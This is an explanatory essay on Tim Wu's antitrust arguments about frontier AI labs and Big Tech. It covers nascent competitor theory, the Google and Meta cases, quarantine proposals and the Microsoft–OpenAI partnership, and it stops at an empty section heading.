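# Tim Wu's antitrust arguments about frontier AI firms and Big Tech partnerships

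## Tim Wu's account of monopoly and what he has said about AI

Tim Wu is a professor at Columbia Law School and one of the best-known American advocates of stronger antitrust law, the law that restrains monopolies and anticompetitive mergers. He holds that the largest US technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Apple, together "Big Tech") have become monopolists that profit from their dominant position, and that companies building artificial intelligence could displace them. The main potential challengers are the frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind is also a frontier lab, but it is already part of Google. Wu wants the law to keep Big Tech from buying the challengers, controlling them or shutting them out of the market. His remarks on AI are scattered across a book, a few newspaper essays and a series of interviews,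 and he doesn't make this argument at length in any of them. Most of the remarks rely on a theory of monopoly that he began developing long before ChatGPT.

Wu has worked in both academia and government. At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, he took part in the first antitrust investigation of Google. From 2021 to 2023 he advised President Biden on technology and competition policy. Biden's agencies pursued cases against Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, and The Nation (2026) noted in May that the Trump administration had so far continued every major one. Three of Wu's books deal with competition: *The Master Switch* (2010), a history of information industries; *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), a case for reviving antitrust; and *The Age of Extraction* (November 2025), on the power of technology platforms.

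### How a monopoly forms and ends

Wu thinks communications industries repeat a cycle. The American telephone business once had room for anyone who wanted to start a local company, and radio began with thousands of stations. A few owners then took over both industries, as well as film. When Wu wrote *The Master Switch*, he expected the internet to be the exception because it had open technical standards and net neutrality, his term for the principle that network operators should not favour some traffic over other traffic. "Frankly, I was wrong," he later told the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, on its podcast.

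Wu now believes that he and other optimists underrated the platform. An ordinary business makes or sells something, while a platform hosts dealings between other people, as a stock exchange or a town market does. Turner Lee and Wu (2025), in *‘The Age of Extraction’*, a podcast conversation at the Brookings Institution, traced platforms back to the central squares of ancient Greek cities. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are Big Tech’s Regulators ‘Cowards’?* (2025), an episode of the podcast *Capitalisn't*, Wu used the Tokyo fish market to explain why platforms tend towards few owners. Once the fish sellers all go to one place, the buyers follow, and then sellers have little choice but to stay. This can happen without anyone behaving badly. Economists call it a network effect, meaning that the service becomes more valuable to each user as others join. Wu does not think that it always ends in a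 single owner, since specialised markets such as the crafts site Etsy survive.

Wu told EFF that big companies have a life cycle, and in his account the bad behaviour comes when they mature. Around 2012, Google still showed few advertisements and Amazon still made life easier for small sellers. A decade later, he thought, both had largely given up improving their core products and turned to defending their position and raising revenue, much as airlines stopped innovating in the 1970s except in pricing and seat size. Feng (2025), reviewing the book for *The American Prospect*, listed the steps Wu thinks a company follows: it makes itself essential to other people's transactions, hinders or buys its rivals, copies the most successful businesses that depend on it, locks its partners in, and then raises the fees.

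Wu calls the last stage extraction, by which he means using market power to take more money, data or attention than a competitive market would allow. His main example is Amazon. Kainoa Lowman's review in Washington Monthly repeats the book's figures: Amazon took about 19 percent of a seller's revenue in 2014 and more than 50 percent on average by 2023, and in 2024 sellers paid it over $56 billion for prominent places in its search results. These figures describe only one company, and Lowman complained that a reader might wonder whether the problem extends beyond Amazon. Lowman thought it did, and listed other cases Wu could have used, including Apple's 30 percent commission on in-app purchases. The pattern may well be general, but Wu does little in the book to show that.

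In Wu's account, either a challenger or the government can break a monopolist's hold. His examples of challengers range from Bell Telephone against Western Union to Apple against IBM. His favourite government intervention is the 1956 settlement between the Justice Department and AT&T, then the national telephone monopoly. It confined AT&T to telecommunications and made it license its patents, including the one on the transistor, free of charge. Wu credits the settlement with letting the American computer and semiconductor industries grow outside AT&T's control. In his theory the two forces work together, because the incumbent will try to deny a challenger the room it needs to grow. He told Chicago Booth Review that antitrust "disables the defenses against market discipline."

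How much credit the government deserves is open to dispute. Wu has also written that the antitrust case against Microsoft in the 1990s cleared the way for today's internet platforms. M.G. Siegler, a former partner at Google's venture fund, rejected this in *Google Lost a Search Antitrust Case. Will Gemini Take the Blame?*, arguing that the internet, not the lawsuit, disrupted Microsoft. The AT&T example is harder to dismiss because the settlement had an identifiable mechanism. It released specific patents and kept the company out of a specific industry. In Microsoft's case, the new technology and the lawsuit arrived together, so no one can observe what would have happened without the lawsuit.

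### Why he ties monopoly to political power

Wu's concern with concentrated industries goes beyond prices. *The Age of Extraction*, as Washington Monthly recounts, describes five steps that lead from the market to the collapse of democracy. The first is monopolization and the second is extraction, which enriches a narrow group at the expense of consumers, workers and smaller businesses. This causes mass resentment, the third step. Democratic government then fails to fix the problem, which is more damaging if voters believe it is protecting the winners. The fifth step is the rise of a strongman. Wu calls this sequence "the real road to serfdom", a play on the title of Friedrich Hayek's 1944 book, which warned of government planning. He gave a shorter version on the podcast *Firewall* in January 2026, saying that when democracy cannot make the system seem fair, "the strong man has a lot of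 appeal", as quoted in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of Tim Wu*.

Turner Lee and Wu also discussed a more direct danger, that when a few companies control how people communicate, whoever governs can easily use them. Wu remarked that Facebook changed course as soon as a new president looked likely to win. Having helped to revive antitrust enforcement, he worried that the White House might use the pending suits to extract political favours from the companies in return for leniency.

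The five-step argument is the weaker of the two. Lowman observed that Wu presents the steps as a sort of natural law without much evidence, and that the early link from monopoly to inequality most needs support. Inflation, immigration and much else also feed resentment, as Wu said when Chicago Booth Review's hosts pressed him on why the Democrats lost in 2024. The argument about political leverage requires only that there be few companies and that the government have something to threaten them with.

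### Two legal tools

American law gives Wu two main ways to act on these concerns. The older is the ban on monopolization in Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890. Being a monopoly is not itself illegal. The plaintiff must show that a company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept that power by excluding rivals, not simply by offering a better product. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld such a finding against Microsoft but reversed the lower court's decision to break the company up, as the California Lawyers Association recounts. More recently, *Avoiding Misguided Remedies in the Google Search Antitrust Case* (Manne, 2025) describes a 2024 ruling that Google's payments to Apple and others to be their default search engine were exclusionary. A second court found that Google had also monopolized advertising technology, but neither judge ordered a breakup (Hendrix,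 2026, *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*).

Merger law lets the authorities act before anyone has a monopoly. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids a company to acquire shares or assets where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and the word "may" allows the authorities to act on a forecast. The section also covers partial stakes, so a large minority investment can fall under it. Wu thinks the agencies wasted this power for years. He told EFF that they failed to block more than a thousand Big Tech mergers in the period around his time at the FTC, and that it was very unlikely that all of them were harmless. One example he returns to is Google's purchase of Waze, a mapping service built on its users' contributions.

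Wu also favours what he calls quarantines, rules that keep a dominant firm out of neighbouring lines of business. He is more hesitant about treating platforms as public utilities with capped prices. He now accepts this for some platforms, but he fears that a regulated monopoly becomes untouchable.

### Where AI companies meet Big Tech

Applying this account to AI requires knowing who supplies whom across four layers of the industry. The bottom layer is the specialised chips on which developers train and run their models. Nvidia sells most of them, and Google and Amazon also design their own. The second layer is cloud computing, in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out data centres full of these chips. The third is the models themselves, and the fourth is the applications that people use, from chatbots to programming tools. Google is active in all four. Economists speak of vertical control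 when one company owns successive layers or has contractual power over them, and of foreclosure when it uses that position to cut rivals off from an input or from customers, or to make access more expensive for them.

The frontier labs therefore depend on companies that they might displace. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* describes how the cloud companies invest in the labs, and the labs spend heavily on cloud services, which the investors book as revenue. The stake in Anthropic alone added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. In July 2024, the competition authorities of the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom jointly warned that such partnerships could steer the market, and that firms with existing market power could extend it into AI.

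Start-ups that build applications depend on model providers in a similar way. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now dominate the model layer and compete in applications with the start-ups that pay for access to their models. This resembles Wu's argument about platforms, but it is Ramzanali and Wheeler's own. The fish-market reasoning does not automatically apply to AI, because someone who asks a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet gains little from the presence of other users, whereas a fishmonger relies on the crowd. The comparison fits better where a lab hosts other companies' products. Wu has stated a different worry about AI, that the owners of the old platforms will absorb it.

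### What he has said about AI, in order

The record of Wu's comments on AI begins with "In Regulating A.I., We May Be Doing Too Much. And Too Little," an essay published in *The New York Times* on 7 November 2023, a week after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Wu's interview with EFF came some time after the boardroom crisis at OpenAI, which happened later that November. In the interview, he mentioned AI only in an aside about OpenAI's nonprofit structure, which he thought had failed.

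Wu made his most pointed statement in a second *Times* essay, published shortly before the 2 September 2025 ruling on what Google must do after losing the search case. He wrote that the technology industry was in "a slow-moving succession drama", and that the central question was whether the dominant platforms, especially Google, could keep their power in the age of AI. Siegler quotes long passages from the essay in order to dispute them.

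*The Age of Extraction* came out that November and discusses AI briefly. Wu asks whether AI will "fortify the platforms or displace them" (quoted by Feng), and he leans towards thinking it will fortify them. According to Washington Monthly, his reasons are that Microsoft and Amazon back OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google, Meta and Elon Musk's X develop their own models and control important routes to customers. The essay is more hopeful than the book, but this is weak evidence that he changed his mind, since he probably finished the book before the essay.

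Most of the rest comes from interviews to promote the book. On 18 November Wu spoke about the dangers of the AI economy at an event that became Intelligence Squared's *How Tech Platforms Threaten Our Future*. Three days later, in The Wall Street Journal's *Biden’s Antitrust Architect on How Big Tech Threatens U.S. Prosperity* (2025), he warned that an unchecked Silicon Valley could grow bloated and lose to foreign competitors. According to the Journal's chapter list, the future of AI takes up a little over a minute of the half-hour programme. Wu described his fear most plainly in a conversation with Turner Lee, published on 24 November. He said AI could force the major platforms to improve, but he fears that the challengers will instead "get bought off" and AI will become one more technology for keeping people where they are. In the Chicago Booth Review episode of 2 December, he compared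 Google to Kronos, the Greek god who ate his children so that none could usurp him, and said that Microsoft had come close to acquiring OpenAI or otherwise neutralising it.

Wu continued to give interviews in 2026. Those listed on ivy.fm include a Reuters podcast of 14 January on whether Big Tech's obsession with AI is bad for the American economy, and a Canadian radio programme of 25 January on whether platform power can be reversed as the AI age begins. In February he spoke with Ezra Klein and others, mainly about platforms and the internet in general. No essay or testimony by Wu on competition in AI has surfaced from 2026.

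The record contains little from Wu on AI chips or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though both matter a great deal to the market. Neither subject comes up in his conversations with EFF, Brookings or *Capitalisn't*. The closest he comes is a proposal in the book, as Feng paraphrases it, for stricter separation between the technology giants and the ownership of "AI infrastructure". That phrase could cover chips and data centres, but it leaves unclear what he would do about either.

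## AI start-ups as challengers, and the case for acting before a monopoly forms

Pieced together from his essays and interviews, Wu's argument about AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. New technologies, usually in the hands of new companies, displace dominant firms.
2. Dominant firms see the threat coming and try to buy the newcomer, control it or shut it out.
3. Once they succeed, the lost competition is very hard to restore.
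4. Enforcers should therefore act while the challenger is young, before anyone can know whether it would have won.

The claim about displacement rests on history. In a conversation with Turner Lee about AI, Wu called American technology "a history of challenge" and added AOL and MCI, which both took on AT&T, to his usual examples. When Turner Lee asked whether selling to a big company isn't every start-up's dream, Wu answered from the public's point of view: "We want challengers to stand and fight."

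Wu's evidence that incumbents see the threat comes mainly from Google. He told Chicago Booth Review that Google realised at least ten years ago that AI could undermine search, its main source of income. It then bought DeepMind, the British lab, and hired as many of the field's scientists as it could. Wu compares this to Kronos eating his children. He also thinks that without antitrust scrutiny somebody would try to buy OpenAI.

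Google's history suggests that it saw the threat, but not that it could stop it. Siegler notes that Google employed the team that invented the concepts behind ChatGPT, yet couldn't turn them into a product until well after OpenAI had done so. He blames large-company habits. In the myth, too, one child escapes and overthrows Kronos. Wu's argument still holds even though buying challengers failed in his favourite example, because it requires only that the tactic works often enough to be worth preventing.

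### The nascent competitor theory

The legal argument predates the AI boom. In *Nascent Competitors* (2020), Wu and Scott Hemphill, a law professor at New York University, defined a nascent competitor as "a firm whose prospective innovation represents a serious future threat to an incumbent." The article came out more than two years before ChatGPT, so applying it to the frontier labs extends the theory.

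A company can be a nascent competitor before it actually competes with the incumbent. In the 1990s nobody could use Netscape's browser in place of Windows, but Microsoft feared that the browser, together with Sun's Java programming language, would become a substitute. Bill Gates said so in an internal memo that later guided the government's case. Hemphill and Wu's second example is Illumina, which had at least 80 percent of the market for DNA-sequencing machines and tried to buy PacBio, a smaller maker whose different technique was becoming cheaper. In 2022 ChatGPT was in roughly the same position relative to Google's search engine as Netscape had been relative to Windows.

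Hemphill and Wu want the law to prohibit anticompetitive conduct "reasonably capable of contributing significantly to the maintenance of the incumbent's market power." They find authority for this in both main antitrust statutes. Section 7 of the Clayton Act works best when the young firm already has a foothold in the incumbent's market. When it has none but the incumbent is a monopolist, enforcers can use Section 2 of the Sherman Act to challenge the purchase of the young firm as an unlawful way of keeping the monopoly. Their model is the 2001 Microsoft decision, in which the appeals court refused to let monopolists "squash nascent, albeit unproven, competitors at will."

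Most young firms fail, which complicates the case for acting early. One strand of American merger law requires proof that the target "probably" would have entered the market and competed successfully, and British law has a similar test. Hemphill (2020), in *Uncertain Harms*, objects that this test counts every chance below one half as zero and rewards an incumbent for buying a newcomer early, while its prospects still look doubtful. Hemphill would instead multiply the potential loss to the public by its likelihood. The Supreme Court has already accepted similar reasoning about drug companies that pay generic manufacturers to stay out of the market. Such a payment can harm consumers even if the generic manufacturer would probably have lost the patent case.

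Many purchases of young firms are harmless, such as those where the buyer wants expertise or a particular technical capability. To identify the harmful ones, Hemphill and Wu rely heavily on evidence of the buyer's plan, such as internal messages, a pattern of buying young rivals, or a price that makes sense only if the buyer gains from ending the competition. They would leave alone purchases by companies that the start-up doesn't threaten. This is their answer to a worry described in Conversable Economist's *The Case for More Activist Antitrust Policy* (2021), that the hope of a buyout is one of the main reasons people found companies.

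Hemphill's argument that there are typically other buyers is weaker for frontier labs than for ordinary start-ups. A photo-sharing app has plenty of possible buyers, but a lab that needs tens of billions of dollars' worth of computing has few, and they include the cloud companies whose other businesses it threatens. Hemphill says that anyone who claims the most threatened firm is also a uniquely valuable patron must prove it, and some labs might well be able to do so.

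### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a dominant company wants to buy an AI start-up. The takeover is certain to save consumers $1 billion because the two firms would stop duplicating each other's work. But it would also eliminate a 10 percent chance that the start-up would become a full rival and bring consumers $50 billion in lower prices and better products.

The expected loss is 10 percent of $50 billion, or $5 billion, which is five times the saving, so enforcers should block the deal. If the start-up's chance is 1 percent, the expected loss is $500 million and they should allow it. The expected loss equals the saving at 2 percent. A court that asked whether the start-up would "probably" have succeeded would allow the deal in both cases, and even at 40 percent, when the expected loss is $20 billion.

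The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are very hard to know. Nobody can reliably tell a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent chance for a young firm in a fast-moving field, and the decision here depends on that difference. The $50 billion estimate is no more certain. An enforcer who raises it to $500 billion can justify blocking the deal on anything above a 0.2 percent chance, and some forecasts for AI are that large.

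A takeover is also less likely to harm consumers if other challengers remain. Suppose two more independent labs each have an 80 percent chance of bringing consumers the same benefit. The takeover then does harm only if both fail, which happens 4 percent of the time if one lab's failure doesn't affect the other's chances. The expected loss at a 10 percent chance falls from $5 billion to $200 million, and enforcers should let the deal through. The true figure would be higher, because some problems, such as a chip shortage, would hurt all the labs at once. Hemphill justifies ambitious enforcement partly by the lack of alternative challengers to powerful incumbents. If the model market has several, his case for protecting any one of them weakens.

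The example also assumes that the start-up keeps its 10 percent chance after enforcers block the sale. If it can't raise money elsewhere, the chance may drop to 1 percent, in which case blocking the deal would do more harm than good.

Hemphill and Wu would have judges look at evidence of the buyer's plan rather than calculate the expected harm, because the incumbent usually understands the threat better than a court does. Hemphill says no exact calculation is needed to see that the expected harm from Facebook's purchase of Instagram might have been very large. This approach is sensible, but part of it works badly in AI. A high price is weak evidence of motive when investors of every kind are paying enormous prices for AI companies.

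### The Google search case

Wu applied this thinking to AI in the *Times* essay published just before the September 2025 ruling on Google. The Week's *The question is what it does for the ecosystem* gives the essay's title as "Google could get broken up this week. Here's what it would mean." Google spent more than $26 billion in 2021 on the default payments that the court had condemned, but Wu thought the larger issue was who would next control how people find information.

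He believed the lawsuit had already helped. He wrote that Google, with "the proverbial policeman at the elbow", had held back from paying Apple and others to feature its chatbot Gemini, and that Apple had chosen ChatGPT for the iPhone. He saw more to gain from a sale of Chrome, which had about 67 percent of the browser market and steered people towards Gemini. PPC Land's *Federal court decision on Google antitrust remedies may transform artificial intelligence landscape* reports that he called Google's records of searches and clicks, which the court might make it license to others, "the high-octane fuel of our A.I. age". He measured success by whether people at companies like Google began quitting to found their own, which was a poor measure for 2025 because the AI boom was drawing engineers into start-ups whatever the court did.

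The Apple example is also weak. Siegler replies that several Apple executives said they had simply picked the leading product, and that Eddy Cue, the Apple executive whose testimony is at issue, never linked the choice to Google's payments. Wu's claim that Google would "surely" have bought the same position for Gemini is a guess about what would have happened without the lawsuit.

In the Chicago Booth Review interview, Wu said the "real table stakes" were whether the case would stop Google from forcing Gemini on everybody as a condition of dealing with it. He put less faith in data sharing, because a company that doesn't want to cooperate has every reason to make the data it hands over useless.

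Judge Amit Mehta's ruling of 2 September 2025 gave Wu much of what he wanted on the condition he cared about most. *The Limits of Antitrust Remedies in the Google Search Case* (MacCarthy, 2025) sets out the main terms. Google kept Chrome and may still pay for favourable placement, but not for exclusivity. It must also share some user data with qualified competitors. The ban on exclusive contracts covers the Gemini app as well as Search, Chrome and Google Assistant, and Google may not require phone makers to install Gemini in order to get the Play app store. These terms govern Google's dealings with distributors and don't stop it from building Gemini into its own products.

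AI was also the reason Mehta did not go further. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," he wrote, as quoted in Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*. No witness at the original trial had called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing presented it as a nascent competitive threat. According to the Hoover Institution, Mehta saw a real prospect of a challenger to Google and preferred market forces to heavy-handed court intervention.

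Hemphill and Wu argue that the law must protect promising nascent competitors because incumbents will attack them. Mehta took up the concept of the nascent competitor but drew almost the opposite lesson, treating the arrival of such competitors as a reason for the court to do less. Hemphill and Wu's article does little to settle this disagreement, since it deals only with when a company has broken the law, not with remedies.

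Several specialists thought he had done too little. In the Financial Times article *Competition Law Won't Break Up Big Tech* (2025), Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School said that courts had found Google liable in three monopoly cases but that little was likely to change. Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (2025) said that Google still dominates search despite its new rivals, and called for a forward-looking policy on AI competition in addition to antitrust.

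Both sides have appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The enforcers want it to uphold the monopoly finding but end Google's permission to share advertising revenue with Apple and others, MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July. In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states warn that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct." Google wants the finding reversed, arguing that competition on the merits never breaks the law, MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026, Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports. An outright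 win for Google would also end the restrictions on Gemini.

### Meta and the cost of acting late

The government's case against Meta shows what happens when enforcers wait. Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Hemphill considers both to have been nascent competitors at the time. The FTC later sued to undo the purchases, but in November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta because the FTC had not shown that the company currently held a monopoly.

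Wu called the ruling "clearly wrong on the merits" in another *Times* essay, which Siegler's *Failing to Realize Why Modern Antitrust Keeps Failing* quotes at length. Wu thought Boasberg should have asked whether Facebook had monopoly power when it bought the two companies. He also thought the evidence of present power was strong, because Meta made an operating profit of $87.1 billion on revenue of $164.5 billion in 2024 and had shown users more advertisements and weakened their privacy without losing them. Boasberg had a legal reason to look at the present, because the FTC sued under a statute that covers only violations that are under way or about to happen.

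The outcome supports Wu's view that late action fails. By the 2025 trial, TikTok had changed what people do on social media. Meta says that friends' posts now make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's news feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). But the outcome fits less well with the defense of waiting in *Nascent Competitors*. Hemphill and Wu argued that time brings out hidden documents and shows how strong the young firm might have been, and that delay should not disqualify a case. If Boasberg's approach stands, delay can disqualify a case whenever the market changes in the meantime.

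The case also weakens the premise that the harm is hard to undo. If TikTok did end Meta's monopoly, buying Instagram had not secured it permanently. Users may still have lost a decade of competition between Meta and Instagram, which no later entrant can restore. Siegler adds that the authorities reviewed and allowed both deals, and that many people mocked the Instagram purchase. Enforcers applying Hemphill's test in 2012 might well have chosen too low a probability.

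The FTC is asking the D.C. Circuit to reinstate its antitrust suit against Meta, as MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported in October. For now, the government has lost all three of its attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. These losses are perhaps the best practical reason for acting early, because a judge who blocks a purchase doesn't have to break up a working company.

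### Leaving it to the market

Some of Wu's opponents think courts should stand back. Coniglio (2025) defended Mehta in *Response to NYT Guest Essay "Google Wins, We Lose"*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. Coniglio argued that breaking up Google never made sense and that judges should apply the law instead of delivering the results that progressives and populists want. The Reason Foundation credits innovation, not courts or regulators, for Google's new competition.

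The two sides have the same disagreement about the 1945 judgment against Alcoa, the American aluminium monopoly. The company had kept adding capacity ahead of demand. Wu, in his essay on Meta, praised Judge Learned Hand for refusing to let "legal niceties" hide an obvious monopoly. The Hoover Institution prefers Alan Greenspan's view that the court condemned Alcoa for being too successful.

The market view explains fairly well how ChatGPT got started, but it is less useful for predicting whether a successful challenger will stay independent. That is Wu's worry, and OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft gives him some grounds for it. Mehta's defenders fear a clumsy breakup, while Wu fears losing the one firm that might have beaten the incumbent, and both mistakes would be irreversible. Banning exclusive contracts risks neither, so that part of Mehta's order is easier to defend than a breakup or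 doing nothing.

In The Nation, Michael Eby criticises Wu from the other direction. He argues that network effects pull digital platforms towards a single dominant firm, a pressure older monopolies never faced, and yet Wu prescribes antitrust. If that is right, saving a challenger may only change which company ends up dominant. The objection has less force for chatbots than for marketplaces, because their network effects are weaker. Wu's programme is also broader than the objection suggests. He told Turner Lee that he wants neutrality rules for the main selling platforms and would let news organisations bargain with them collectively.

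A harder problem for Wu is that antitrust leaves investors' incentives untouched. Google's founders told investors in a letter when it went public that it would not be a normal company and would not maximise their wealth. But Wu told Chicago Booth Review that they gave it an ordinary corporate structure, and that investor pressure gradually wore away the promise. Asked whether removing that pressure would cure the drive towards monopoly and extraction, he said it "would do a lot." A lab that fought off Google and stayed independent would still have shareholders who expected it to grow, and blocking its sale would not change that.

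## Keeping AI developers separate from Big Tech, tested on the Microsoft–OpenAI deal

Most of the ties between the frontier labs and Big Tech are investments and supply contracts, so a rule against buying challengers would not cover them. A quarantine, Wu's rule for keeping a dominant firm out of neighbouring businesses, would cover more. He explained it to EFF without applying it to AI. He meant it for any company that is "the unquestioned master of this particular area of commerce", as Amazon may be in online shopping or Google in search.

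A quarantine is one form of structural separation, the general term for rules that keep related businesses under different owners. It sets no prices and leaves the original monopoly alone, but it covers every kind of expansion, including products the company develops in-house. Among Wu's other options, blocking a merger stops one purchase, but the would-be buyer can still build a competing product itself. A breakup takes away businesses the company already owns, usually after years of litigation. Utility regulation, the option that makes Wu hesitate, leaves the company whole and controls its prices.

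Wu conceded to EFF that Google might do a good job in a side market such as shopping. But he objected that a platform owner can subsidise the new business from its monopoly profits and favour its own products. He pointed out that banks are already kept out of many industries, and that nobody set up the electricity network to dominate the market for appliances.

He also said the idea came more from his "net neutrality side" than his antitrust side, and called it "explicitly distributional" because it is meant to bring more companies into the economy. A court can punish a monopolist for excluding rivals, but it can't order a company out of a market merely because more owners would make the economy healthier. A quarantine of AI would therefore probably need an act of Congress or a settlement that the company accepted. Wu admitted that he didn't know exactly how to achieve it, and that who should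 run such rules was a harder question.

### The AT&T model

Wu's ideal is the 1956 AT&T settlement. By his account, barring AT&T from other businesses left computing to IBM and other companies then new to the field, and making its patents free helped semiconductor companies get started.

Unlike the newcomers of 1956, which needed AT&T's inventions but didn't have to rent its equipment, OpenAI and Anthropic have their own inventions but need the incumbents' data centres. A copy of the 1956 settlement would keep Microsoft out of AI models, but it wouldn't get OpenAI any chips.

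The timing also differs, because AT&T had not yet taken over computing when the settlement shut it out, whereas Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta already build models. A complete quarantine would force Google to part with DeepMind and Gemini, which amounts to a breakup. It would also remove some of the strongest competitors from the model market, at least until they were running independently under new owners.

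Wu applied the idea to AI in a November 2025 WIRED interview, where he called the quarantine of AI from Big Tech "pretty important". His interviewer, Steven Levy, replied that nearly every new AI company already had a deal with Big Tech. Microsoft's deal with OpenAI is the best documented of these deals.

### Who controlled what at OpenAI

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent fifteen months examining the partnership. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets out the partnership's terms up to January 2025. The later terms in the table come from announcements by OpenAI in October 2025 and Microsoft (2026) the following April. "API" means the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models, and "AGI" means artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broadly human abilities.

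| Date | Microsoft's money or stake | Computing | OpenAI's technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | Microsoft is the exclusive supplier | Microsoft alone may commercialise what the partnership produces |
| January 2023 | A further $10 billion | Still exclusive | Microsoft has an exclusive licence, except for AGI; both companies may sell products |
| January 2025 | Over $13 billion in total | Microsoft gets first refusal on new capacity and keeps the API | Exclusive licence continues |
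| October 2025 | About 27 percent, worth about $135 billion | API stays exclusive to Microsoft's cloud, Azure | Exclusive rights until AGI |
| April 2026 | Still a major shareholder | OpenAI may sell on any cloud, but products normally reach Azure first | Non-exclusive licence through 2032 |

At the start, OpenAI decided what to research, while Microsoft controlled OpenAI's computing and route to market. Microsoft could appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, but it never did. Leaving Microsoft would have been slow for OpenAI. According to the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving its work onto Azure 17 months after the deal.

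By 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but it had no right to a board seat, and its votes covered only the usual protections for a financial investor. Its real power came from its contracts with OpenAI. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft's hold over OpenAI's supply of computing power had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. Early that year OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration never happened. Apple approached OpenAI in the same period about putting ChatGPT into its devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content to let that deal go ahead.

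The boardroom crisis of November 2023 showed the extent and limits of Microsoft's power over OpenAI. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before OpenAI's board announced that it had dismissed chief executive Sam Altman. Microsoft then hired Altman and offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, most of whom were threatening to resign. The CMA concluded that Altman might not have returned without this support, but that OpenAI's executives and employees also influenced the outcome. Microsoft then gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the deal.

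OpenAI began to find other backers. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion from Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Nvidia and others, including Microsoft. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres. New investors diluted Microsoft's holding, which OpenAI put at 32.5 percent before its recent funding rounds and about 27 percent after the October 2025 restructuring, when the company's implied value was about $500 billion.

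The remaining exclusivity broke down in 2026. Directions on Microsoft (2026), from an analyst firm that follows the company, describes a February agreement under which Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents, and OpenAI would buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own chips. OpenAI had already arranged to use Google's cloud the previous summer. Microsoft considered suing Amazon and OpenAI, according to press reports cited by Quartz (2026), but instead agreed to the looser terms in April.

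Microsoft no longer decides where OpenAI runs or sells its models, but it still takes in a great deal of money from OpenAI. OpenAI owes it a share of revenue through 2030, now capped at a fixed total. The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the rate as 20 percent. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, found that Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from its dealings with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, far more than it had invested by the end of 2024. Microsoft doesn't disclose how much of that revenue is profit. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that revenue from OpenAI in the following quarter was $10 billion, or about 11 percent of Microsoft's total.

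These events count partly against Wu. OpenAI loosened its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft without any quarantine, mainly because it had become valuable enough for other companies to want it. But those companies included Amazon and Google, so OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft and more on the rest of Big Tech, which is roughly the situation Levy described.

### Why the British regulator couldn't act

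British law recognises three levels of control over a company: being able to influence its policy materially, being able to determine that policy, and owning a controlling interest. Moving up a level can trigger a merger review. The CMA found that Microsoft had reached the first level in 2019 and now had a high degree of influence, but hadn't reached the second. The CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership, and it said explicitly that it had not cleared the deal of competition concerns.

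In 2019 the regulator's staff saw no reason to investigate, because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. When Microsoft sent a briefing note about the $10 billion agreement in February 2023, they again decided against an inquiry, because Microsoft's level of influence hadn't changed. By 2025 the deadline for reviewing the 2019 investment had long passed, and no one had assessed the deal's effect on competition. This history provides some of the best support for Wu's case for acting early, although a regulator in 2019 would have had very little evidence.

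Critics suspected political influence, and TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove, who said Big Tech had persuaded the prime minister to "defang our competition regulator". The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) does look odd, because the inquiry formally launched on 4 March 2025 and the decision came the next day, but the authority had been gathering evidence since December 2023. Its decision relies on specific changes to the contract, especially those of January 2025 that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing.

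### How a partial stake can make foreclosure pay

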